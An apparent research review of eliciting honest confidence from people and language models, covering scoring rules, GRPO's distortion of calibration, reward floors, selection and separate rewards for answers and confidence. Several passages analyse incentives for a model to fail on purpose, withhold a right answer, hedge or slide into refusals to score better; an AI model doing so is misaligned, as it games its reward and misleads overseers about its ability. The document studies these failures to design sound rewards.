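The chance of winning is highest when the reported confidence q equals the true confidence p, and with honest reporting it rises with p. An expected-utility agent therefore gives its best answer and states its true confidence, however risk-averse it is. At p = 0.7, the chance of winning is 74.5% with an honest report, 71.9% with the hedged report of 0.47, and 50% with deliberate failure.

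The same formula describes a fair coin toss between two tasks that both pay in tickets. Heads gives a winning ticket for a right answer, and tails gives a ticket that wins with probability 1 − (q − c)². Random-task payment works for the joint reward only if the draw doesn't favour the confidence task. Drawing the confidence task two thirds of the time is equivalent to a Brier weight of 2, and the agent then does better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever p is below one half. An experimenter could make this mistake by asking one question and two separately scored confidence questions about the answer, then choosing among the three with equal probability.

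The matching-probabilities method, which Karni analysed in 2009, is safe under any such draw because it gives the same average chance of winning as the joint reward paid in tickets, so the confidence task alone favours the best answer. By contrast, under the ordinary lottery-ticket score, an honest report wins with probability 1 − p(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 0 to one half.

Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, presents matching probabilities as a list of 100 choices. In row 1, the person chooses between $8 if her answer is right and a 1% chance of $8. In row 2, the alternative is a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. The experimenter then draws one row at random and pays her for her choice in it. Someone who thinks her answer is 70% likely to be right should bet on it in the first 70 rows and take the lottery in the rest. A false report gives her the worse option in some rows and never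 a better one.

This argument uses only dominance. The ordinary lottery-ticket score needs the stronger assumption that people multiply their own belief by the stated odds, as if both were known probabilities. Healy describes the evidence on this assumption from outside scoring rules as mostly negative. The list also preserves the incentive to give the best answer, because a better answer improves the bet in every row and leaves the lotteries unchanged.

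### People still misreport

Danz and colleagues tested lottery-ticket payment in a setting where they knew what an honest report would be. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one. Before seeing further evidence, the students reported the chance that the urn was red. A report of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

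All groups read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. They differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
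| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. For probabilities other than 50%, more of the false reports moved towards the middle than towards the nearer end of the scale. The false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, so they were not just slips. Attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

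The figures on the screen may be one reason. At a true probability of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Stating 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. The student loses 5 points in one case and gains 15 in the other, which looks attractive if she forgets that red is four times as likely. Her overall chance of winning falls only slightly, from 84% to 83%. Some students wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

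A different proper score can't remove this temptation because, as Healy notes, the condition for honest reporting fixes the ratio between the gain in one case and the loss in the other. Near a true probability of 80%, the gain in the unlikely case must be about four times the loss in the likely one under any smooth proper score.

Danz and colleagues dropped the question in another group to check that it wasn't causing confusion. These people knew the probability of red and chose directly among the pairs of winning chances. Most still failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

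Another group started without figures and saw its chances of winning only after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This treatment is the closest to how a model learns, because people learned from results rather than instructions, but it didn't reproduce the pull towards the centre that hedging predicts. In the last two rounds, for probabilities other than 50%, 28% of reports erred towards the nearer extreme and 9% towards the centre.

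The bias can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people choose whether to enter a tournament and state how they expect to rank. When participants didn't see figures for the belief payment, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men entered. The gap in stated confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures, and confidence no longer helped explain entry.

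The pull might take a different form under the joint reward. With the ordinary ticket score, an agent that reports 50% has the same chance of winning whether its answer is right or wrong. With the joint reward, this happens at a report of 0, where the chance is one half. If people want equal chances, they would then understate their confidence at every p. If they are instead drawn to the middle of the scale, they would still overstate low probabilities. An experiment that paid the joint reward in tickets and displayed the chances could distinguish between these explanations.

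Later work mostly supports the warning. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyses the original data and confirms the pull to the centre. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reviews many such tests and finds that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs don't produce honest reports in practice.

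Matching probabilities may not solve the problem either. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a 2026 study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared lottery-ticket scoring and a version of matching probabilities with simply asking people online. The methods with better theoretical properties didn't always give better data. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) finds that reports also depend on an uninformative default value suggested by the question's design, even under incentives that pass both theoretical and behavioural tests.

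These findings are about how people read and weigh lotteries. They cast doubt on using lottery tickets to learn what people believe, but the mathematics still holds for an agent that does maximise its chance of winning.

### Smaller payments for confidence

Another remedy is to pay very little for the stated confidence. According to Healy, Leonard Savage proposed this in 1971, along with payment in probabilities.

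Making the confidence payment small helps when a coin decides which part of the reward counts, though not when the reward sums both parts. For the agent with utility −exp(−x), dividing the Brier penalty by ten moves the report at p = 0.7 from 0.64 to 0.69. It also removes the gain from deliberate failure, even without the extra point on the confidence payment. At p = 0.3, trying now has an expected utility of −0.92, compared with −1.00 for failing deliberately. Any penalty below about 0.49 of its original size removes that gain for this agent, but a more risk-averse agent would need a smaller penalty. The drawback is a weak incentive to report confidence accurately, because the loss from misstating it is also only a tenth as large.

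Whether small payments protect the answer depends on the question. Pęski and Stewart consider a test in two halves, after which a person states how much she expects her score to improve from the first half to the second. She could raise the improvement by failing the first half on purpose, but she loses an expected point on the test for each expected point of improvement she gains this way. The test payment therefore outweighs the gain if it is large enough. If the test is drawn for payment with probability α, and the prizes are R for the test and R′ for the belief, it is enough that αR is at least (1 − α)R′.

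For other questions, no payment for the belief is small enough to rule out hedging. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same four-option question four times, after which the person states her chance of getting at least one right. If she gives a different answer each time, she is certain to get exactly one right. If her best option has a 30% chance of being correct, repeating it raises her expected score from 25% to 30% but lowers her chance of at least one right answer from 100% to 30%. Under matching probabilities, she then does better by spreading her answers when the expected prize for the belief is more than about 11% of the expected prize for a perfect score. If her best option has a 26% chance, the limit is about 2%, and it falls to zero as her options become equally likely.

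A model could face the same choice if a trainer rewarded it for several attempts at a problem and also scored its confidence that at least one was right. Repeating its best answer would maximise its average mark, but varying its attempts would make it more certain that at least one was right. The trainer can avoid this conflict by asking for the expected number of right answers instead, because that number rises with the average mark.

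### Asking about a different event

Pęski and Stewart show that if the answer doesn't affect the event being forecast, an experimenter can always reward the forecast without changing which answer is best, provided she pays in chances of winning a fixed prize.

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, use this to recover beliefs that depend on the answer. Under their "counterfactual scoring rule", the person reports what she would believe after each answer she could have given, and all of these reports are scored whichever answer she gave. On a multiple-choice question, she states the probability that each option is right.

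In the earlier example, the options had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and a Brier weight of 2 led the agent to choose the least likely one. If the agent instead states a probability for every option, its expected total penalty is 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.72, whichever option it chooses. Any reward for correctness then favours one of the likelier options. The four stated probabilities still include the agent's confidence in its chosen answer.

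The extra questions aren't always necessary. In a seminar abstract from June 2026, Chen and colleagues describe a newer version of the rule that splits a question into a part the task payment already covers and a remainder. The remainder determines how many questions the experimenter must ask. For a right-or-wrong answer, the chance of being right equals the expected mark, so there is no remainder, and matching probabilities can elicit that chance with one question. The counterfactual rule is more useful for graded work, where a teacher might want the chance that an essay passes as well as its expected mark.

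Free text is harder, because a model can't state a probability for every answer it might have written. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping the possible answers when there are too many, but this keeps the protection only if the person has no reason to switch answers within a group. A trainer could also fix a list of candidate answers in advance and ask for the probability that each is right. But the model's own answer may not be on the list, and if the trainer adds it afterwards, the model again influences which event it forecasts.

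Experimenters sometimes hide the belief question until the person has answered. Pęski and Stewart doubt that this works when the questions repeat, because people learn to expect the belief question. A model trained on thousands of questions that each ask for an answer and a confidence could adapt in the same way.

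## Whether training gives a model an attitude to risk

The hedging described so far requires an agent with a concave utility function. No trainer writes one into a joint reward, and there is a simple argument that training won't produce one by accident either.

Most algorithms that train language models on rewards are policy-gradient methods. They estimate how the expected reward would change if each output became slightly more probable, and adjust the model in the direction that raises it. The expected reward is an average, so it doesn't depend on how much the reward varies. At p = 0.7 under correctness plus Brier, the honest report earns 0.49 points on average and counts the same as an output that always earns 0.49. The hedged report of 0.47 is safer but has a lower average, so training should make the honest report more common.

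The argument assumes that the update follows the average reward and that the number entering the update is the score itself, not a nonlinear function of it. Several ordinary training steps violate one of these assumptions, and most of them push the model away from hedging and towards overconfidence.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested how this division affects forecasts of chance events. They compared GRPO with a version that skips the division and with two other policy-gradient methods, PPO and RLOO. PPO trains a second model to predict the expected reward, while RLOO compares each output's reward with the average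 reward of the others in its group. All four methods used the logarithmic score as the reward.

The first test was a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden chance of a "yes". The "model" was little more than a table that picked one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The researchers used results from a laboratory screen and held back some genes for testing.

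| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, the model trained with GRPO ended up giving the highest available probability, 0.99, for every category with a true chance above one half, and the lowest, 0.01, for every category below it. Its forecasts were on the right side of one half 75% of the time, but its stated confidence was 99%, which accounts for the error of 0.24. The accuracy score did not reveal this overconfidence, because it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls.

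To illustrate the mechanism, suppose an event has a 70% chance, the reward is minus the Brier penalty, and a group of four outputs contains the probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle columns show each reward minus the group's average reward.

| Stated probability | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, no division | Average, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
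| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without division by the standard deviation, training favours the honest 0.7. The rewards vary much less when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.057) than when it doesn't (0.168), so the division roughly triples the weight of the likely outcome relative to the unlikely one. The update then favours 0.9, as it would if the event had an 87% chance.

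The drift also reinforces itself. If the forecasts cluster around some value r, the spread when the event doesn't happen is r/(1 − r) times the spread when it does. This ratio is the same for every smooth proper score, because the condition for honest reporting fixes the relative slopes of f and g. The update therefore pushes forecasts towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the stated odds. Forecasts of 70% for a 70% event are pushed towards about 84%, and from there towards 93%. The forecast for any event with a chance above one half ends up near certainty. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that the effect extends to strictly proper scores in general, and this calculation supports that for smooth scores when the forecasts are close together.

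An overconfident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks the rare large loss to the size of the frequent small gain. The update therefore depends more on how often an output beats the average than on how much it wins or loses. A risk-averse agent would give the large loss extra weight, whereas GRPO in this setting encourages overconfidence instead of hedging.

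The same thing happened with larger models in two forecasting projects. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier penalty as its reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish. The researchers controlled this with extra penalties and limits on length.

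In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search news archives and forecast events with two or more outcomes. The division made the model's Brier and logarithmic scores worse, whichever of the two the model was trained on, and left the accuracy of its top choice about the same. *AlphaBet* also proves that, for a fixed body of evidence and large groups, the division reweights each outcome's probability by the inverse of its spread. With several outcomes, this can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes, though in their runs it sharpened forecasts.

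### When the forecast is about the model's own answer

In these experiments, one event decides the reward of every output in the group. When a model answers a question, by contrast, each output can give a different answer, and the grader marks each one separately. If a large group contains both right and wrong answers, training divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation, which doesn't change the direction of the update for that question.

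*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives a related result for rewards that depend on correctness alone. With such rewards, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of a right answer, rather than the probability itself. In large groups, the slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. This changes how much weight each question gets in training without creating an incentive to give a worse answer to any of them.

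The problem returns when all the answers in a group get the same grade. With two outputs, the smallest possible group, and a reward of correctness plus Brier, the division turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1. If p = 0.7 and the answers are independent, one is right and the other wrong 42% of the time, and the right one gets +1 whatever the confidences are. Both are right 49% of the time, and then the more confident output gets +1. Both are wrong only 9% of the time, and then the less confident one gets +1. Confidence therefore rises towards 1, although the reward is strictly proper.

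Larger groups are less often unanimous. With 16 independent answers, all are right in about 0.3% of groups at p = 0.7 and in 44% at p = 0.95. If a model gives the same answer every time, every group is unanimous.

Repeated answers can also undo the protection against deliberate failure. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a certain kind of question and always gives the same answer to any one question. Some of its outputs give that answer at 30% confidence, and others say "banana" at 0% confidence. The attempts earn 0.51 if right and −0.09 if wrong, an average of 0.09, while "banana" earns 0, so training favours the attempts if there is no division. The division makes the gap between the two kinds of output the same size whether the answer is right or wrong. The attempts then score below "banana" 70% of the time and above it by the same amount the other 30%, so training favours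 "banana". The same happens whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

This calculation covers an extreme case, and real groups fall somewhere between identical and independent answers. It can't explain why Tan and colleagues' models lost accuracy under safe rewards, because they skip the division. But it is a reason to skip the division, or to divide by the spread over a whole batch of questions, which hardly depends on the outcome of any one question.

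### Floors, pass marks and judges

Training can involve two kinds of clipping, and only one is a problem. PPO and GRPO both use the other kind, which limits the size of each update so that one batch can't change the model too much. Bereket and Leskovec varied this limit in their simulation from the usual 0.2 down to a very tight 0.001, and the calibration error of the three unbiased or nearly unbiased methods stayed below 0.01.

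Clipping the reward, by contrast, can encourage a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose a trainer avoids large negative rewards by replacing anything below −0.25 with −0.25. Under correctness plus Brier, a wrong answer at 50% confidence already receives −0.25, so raising the confidence further doesn't reduce the reward if the answer is wrong and increases it if the answer is right. Stating certainty now gives an average reward of p − 0.25(1 − p), which is higher than the honest average of p² whenever p is between 0.25 and 1. A model that is right 30% of the time therefore does best by claiming 100% confidence. The floor works like limited liability, which lets a company's owners keep the gains from a gamble without bearing the whole loss.

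Even a mild floor on probabilities stops the logarithmic score from being proper for some beliefs. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when they compute the score, and prove that a forecaster who thinks an outcome is less likely than that would do very slightly better by stating 0 than by stating their actual belief.

A pass mark can push either way, depending on where the trainer sets it:

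- If an output passes only when its joint reward is at least 0.8, it must be right and state a confidence of at least 0.55. The model gains nothing by stating less, and nothing distinguishes 0.55 from 1.
- If it passes at −0.05 or more, every right answer passes, and so does a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.22 or less. A model that always states 0.2 can't fail, whatever it answers.

With the low pass mark, the model learns to insure itself completely, and "banana" passes as easily as a serious attempt.

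Many tasks have no automatic grader, so a trainer may ask another model to judge the whole output, including the stated confidence. If the judge's marks rise steeply from terrible to acceptable and slowly from good to excellent, they are a concave function of quality. A learner that maximises its average mark then behaves like a risk-averse agent rewarded with the underlying score. For example, if the mark were −exp(−x), where x is the joint reward, the best report at p = 0.7 would again be 0.47. Training can therefore produce hedging even if the model has no dislike of risk, so the trainer should check that the final reward is proper after every floor, pass mark and judge has been applied.

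### Keeping only the best output

Some trainers sample several outputs, keep the one with the highest reward and train the model to imitate it. This creates the same incentive as a forecasting contest with a single prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who give an event chances of 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she states 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she now thinks she has an 80% chance of the prize. Her expected score gets worse, but the prize depends only on who scores highest.

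Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

The four forecasts in the table above show what happens when training selects the output with the best score. The trainer keeps the output that states 0.9 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and the one that states 0.6 when it doesn't. The trainer never keeps the honest forecast of 0.7, because another output always scores better once the outcome is known. Each further round can push the forecasts further apart.

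When outputs contain different answers, selection favours confidence even more strongly. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and the trainer keeps the best of eight independent attempts. At least one attempt is right 94% of the time, and the trainer then keeps the right answer with the highest confidence. Low confidence, which would be honest here, wins only in the remaining 6% of cases, when every attempt is wrong. Selecting on correctness alone is less harmful, since it makes right answers more common. A trainer who wants to use selection can do this and handle confidence in a separate step.

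Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. For two forecasters, the chance can be one half plus half the difference between their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the first forecaster then expects to win 50.5% of the time by stating 80% and 49.4% by stating 95%, so honesty is again the better strategy. But the advantage is so small that one event reveals almost nothing about who is the better forecaster. If each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the chance of picking the better forecaster approaches 1 over many independent events. An ordinary policy-gradient update avoids the problem more directly, because it uses every output in proportion to its score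 instead of picking a winner.

### Drawing one task at random in training

The standard protection against hedging in people is to pay them for one task chosen at random. A trainer might similarly toss a coin for each output and reward either correctness or calibration. For a learner that follows the average reward, as for any risk-neutral agent, this changes only the noise.

At p = q = 0.7, half the summed reward is 0.455 for a right answer and −0.245 for a wrong one, with a variance of 0.10. The coin-toss reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one on heads, and −0.09 and −0.49 on tails. Its average is the same, 0.245, but its variance is 0.33. With the coin toss, the trainer would need about three times as many outputs to estimate the average equally well, and the incentives would be the same.

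With GRPO's division, tossing the coin once for a whole group can stop the model from learning to answer correctly. Suppose every output in a group states 30% confidence, and some are right. On heads, right answers score 1 point more than wrong ones. On tails, only the Brier penalty counts, and wrong answers score 0.4 more than right ones. The division makes these two gaps the same size, so they cancel on average. The same happens at any shared confidence below 50%.

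There is a better case for using lottery-ticket payment in training. If the trainer turns the joint reward into a chance of receiving 1 point instead of 0, the variance at p = 0.7 rises only from 0.10 to 0.19. Because only two rewards are possible, a floor or uneven scale applied later can't distort the incentives, as long as 1 still counts for more than 0. However, the tickets don't remove the effect of the division, because the spread of winning and losing tickets still depends on whether the answer was right.

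### Models that are told the scoring rule

All of this concerns what training reinforces. A model that has finished training isn't updated by a scoring rule it reads in its prompt, and it may respond with habits it learned from human writing or from earlier training. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model acts as if it dislikes risk.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. All the models were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. Their estimates imply that Qwen3-8B would choose a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20% over one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% only if the riskier portfolio returned at least about 6%. For Ministral 3 8B, the riskier portfolio would have to return about 9%. Buchanan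 and Foster could also set a Llama model's attitude to risk to a chosen target by fine-tuning it.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether models avoid or seek risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) finds GPT-4o and o1-mini more risk-averse than human participants in lottery choices. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people in a betting task, but Claude, DeepSeek and o4-mini sought risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, its best-known rival, describes which gambles Gemma-2-9B prefers. In Buchanan and Foster's own tests, adding a third option plainly worse than the other two changed how strongly most models preferred one of those two. A utility function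 fitted to one set of gambles is therefore a weak guide to how a model will report confidence.

In direct tests, models mostly did not adjust to stated penalties for wrong answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. An external rule that made it abstain whenever its stated confidence was below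 the threshold would have removed most of its losses.

An honest model should report the same confidence at every penalty here, because the penalty depended on whether the model answered and its stated confidence didn't affect its score. The steady confidence therefore isn't a fault. The model failed in deciding whether to answer, where it did the opposite of what a risk-averse agent would do.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the effect of the stakes from the effect of the wording. The scoring rule in the prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Across twelve versions of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Even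 when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was right, the models barely applied the threshold. The 91% abstention rate was therefore a response to the added line and not a sign of caution.

Larger models respond more to a stated confidence threshold, t. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure, which seems too cautious. Prompts can also change a model's behavior without setting a numeric threshold. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found that prompts praising caution led GPT-OSS-20B to make fewer confident errors and use more tentative wording, while prompts praising competence led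 to shorter and riskier answers.

None of these experiments rewarded the stated confidence itself, so they leave open whether a trained model would hedge under a joint reward described in its prompt. A prompt could give the formula c − (q − c)² and, in a second version, multiply every reward by ten. A risk-neutral model would state the same confidence both times, while the risk-averse agent of the earlier examples would state a much lower one for the larger rewards. The two prompts would need identical wording apart from the numbers, since Moon's results show that a single line can have a large effect.

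## Giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards

A joint reward is a single number for the whole output, so training raises or lowers the probability of an answer and its confidence together. A trainer can instead use correctness to train only the answer and the confidence score to train only the confidence.

### Which tokens each reward trains

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A policy-gradient update changes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Under a joint reward, every token in an output gets the same push, up or down. With separate rewards, the trainer takes four steps:

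1. The model writes its answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. A grader marks the answer, and the trainer scores the confidence, for example with −(q − c)².
3. For each of the two rewards, the trainer subtracts the group's average.
4. The correctness result trains the tokens before the marker, and the score trains the tokens after it.

The earlier group of eight outputs for a hard question has one right answer, six wrong ones and one "Unknown" at confidence 0. The seven attempts all state 15% confidence.

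| Output | Joint reward, k = 2, all tokens | Separate rewards, answer tokens | Separate rewards, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | −0.36 | +0.875 | −0.62 |
| Each wrong answer | +0.04 | −0.125 | +0.08 |
| "Unknown" | +0.09 | −0.125 | +0.11 |

The joint reward made the right answer rarer and "Unknown" more common. Separate rewards reverse both effects, so "Unknown" becomes less common, like any other wrong answer. Writing 0 after "Unknown" still earns a good confidence score, but that score only makes the model more likely to write 0 once it has already written "Unknown", where 0 is the accurate confidence.

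Giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards removes the direct gain from deliberate failure for every score at every weight. This includes the logarithmic score, which no finite bonus for correctness could make safe. On hard questions, the answer tokens also keep the full incentive they have in correctness-only training, whereas adding a Brier penalty to the correctness reward weakens that incentive. Separate rewards also help with graded essays, since the grade can train the essay while a Brier penalty trains a separate forecast of whether it will pass.

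Separate rewards also prevent hedging between the two tasks, because a gain on one reward can't offset a token's loss on the other. They don't remove risk aversion within the confidence task, so a judge with a concave scale would still pull reported confidence towards one half.

### Scoring an answer that is already fixed

Bani-Harouni and colleagues separate the two rewards most completely, by training only the confidence. They put the finished answer in the prompt, have the model pick a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence, and reward that number with the clipped logarithmic score. With Llama-3-8B on the TriviaQA question set, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023. The model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%. Accuracy was 63.1% before and after training.

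The same weights still produce both the answer and the confidence. An update that makes "2 out of 10" more probable after a doubtful answer also changes the weights that compute later answers. If the model's signs of doubt also lead it to refuse, refusals could become more common even though no reward favoured them. This method would not correct that, because it does not reward correct answers.

Accuracy also shifted slightly in four other models. It fell from 66.6% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% for Gemma-2-9B, and both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. The two Qwen models changed by less than half a point. Since accuracy moved in both directions, this looks like drift rather than a learned tendency to fail.

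Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone. A trainer could easily remove the drift by switching the added weights off while the model writes its answer and on while it states its confidence, which would leave the answers unchanged.

### Stating the confidence before the answer

Some users need the confidence first, for example to send a hard question to a stronger model before the original model tries to answer it. In *Confidence Before Answering*, the model states its confidence within about 10 tokens. A model that solved the same mathematics problems before stating its confidence needed about 840.

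When a model states its confidence before answering, it is forecasting the correctness of an answer that doesn't exist yet, and it can influence whether the forecast comes true. Suppose one reward covers the whole output, and the model states 20% but then finds the right answer while working on the problem. It can give that answer or give a wrong one that fits the low forecast.

| Reward for the whole output | Right answer after stating 20% | Wrong answer after stating 20% | Failing pays if the stated confidence is below |
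|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 0.36 | −0.04 | Never |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | −0.28 | −0.08 | 25% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.61 | −0.22 | 27% |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.64 | −0.04 | 50% |

At k = 2, the model scores higher by withholding an answer it knows is right. If it had answered first, it could have stated 100% and earned a full point. An unsafe reward therefore does more damage when the confidence comes first. Under a safe joint reward, withholding a right answer never scores higher, because a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence.

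With separate rewards, the confidence score doesn't train the answer tokens, but a confidence stated before the answer can still influence it. Suppose the model would be right 40% of the time if it tried, but usually refuses after writing "0%". If the trainer scores each confidence against the result of the same output, stating 40% earns −0.24 on average and stating 0% followed by a refusal earns 0. Training therefore moves the confidence towards 0%, and the model refuses more often. The correctness reward discourages these refusals only if the model sometimes answers correctly after writing "0%".

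CoCA, the method in *Confidence Before Answering*, scores each confidence against the share of right answers in the whole group, so stating 0% and refusing to answer no longer guarantees an accurate forecast. With 16 outputs and a 40% success rate, one output that does this lowers the expected share only to 37.5%. Its average penalty is about 0.15, compared with 0.015 for stating 40% and trying to answer.

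The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with separate rewards, and trained another copy with both rewards applied to the whole output.

| Tests | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.9% | 52.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Code | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

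The gap in mathematics comes almost entirely from one competition with 30 questions, on which the copy trained with a joint reward got four right and the copy trained with separate rewards got one. The clearest difference is on code, where the joint copy gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 52% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 74% for the separate copy.

This experiment provides little evidence about deliberate failure, because the joint copy's confidence score also used the group's share of right answers. In a group of 16, a deliberately wrong answer would lose a full point for correctness and could improve its confidence score by at most about 0.12.

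Training order matters more. The refusals at confidence 0.003 described earlier appeared during a full pass through the data that trained only confidence. One refused question was a routine exercise in finding the value of x that makes two short vectors parallel. The group average does not prevent these refusals, because if every output refuses, a confidence of 0 is accurate.

The collapse could happen even if the score trained only the confidence tokens. On questions the model usually gets wrong, outputs with a confidence near 0 score best. If low confidence tends to lead to a refusal, the model refuses more often, and a confidence near 0 then scores best on more questions. With no reward for correctness, nothing stops this cycle. A trainer who works in stages should therefore hold the answers fixed in the second stage, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, or reward correctness throughout.

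Stating the confidence first also has a drawback that no reward can remove, since the model must do it before working through the problem. If it solves half of a set of similar problems and its working shows which half, it can state 100% or 0% at the end but only 50% at the start. In mathematics, the CoCA model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 73% of the time, compared with 85% for a model that answered first and was trained on correctness plus Brier. The CoCA model did slightly better on code and factual questions, where the working may give less indication of whether the answer is right.

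Having to state a confidence before answering can lower a small model's accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness got 57% on code, but 39% when asked to do this. The CoCA version got 47%, so the confidence reward didn't cause the loss.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a stronger reason to separate the rewards. They argue that for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that improves calibration. The argument has four steps:

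1. The model's average confidence is higher than its share of right answers.
2. Its right outputs tend to state higher confidence than its wrong ones.
3. Training for accuracy makes right outputs more common, which raises average confidence.
4. Calibration requires a lower average confidence. One way to get it is to make high-confidence outputs rarer, and those are right more often than the others.

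The algebra is correct, but its calibration gradient assumes that accuracy is fixed. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it states 95% confidence in the right answers and 85% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training raises the share of right answers to 50%, average confidence rises to 90%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to 40 points.

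This holds generally when we measure miscalibration by the squared gap and let accuracy vary. The term that Ma and colleagues find, the covariance between correctness and confidence, then becomes that covariance minus the variance of correctness. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance. For an overconfident model, a step towards higher accuracy therefore never widens the gap.

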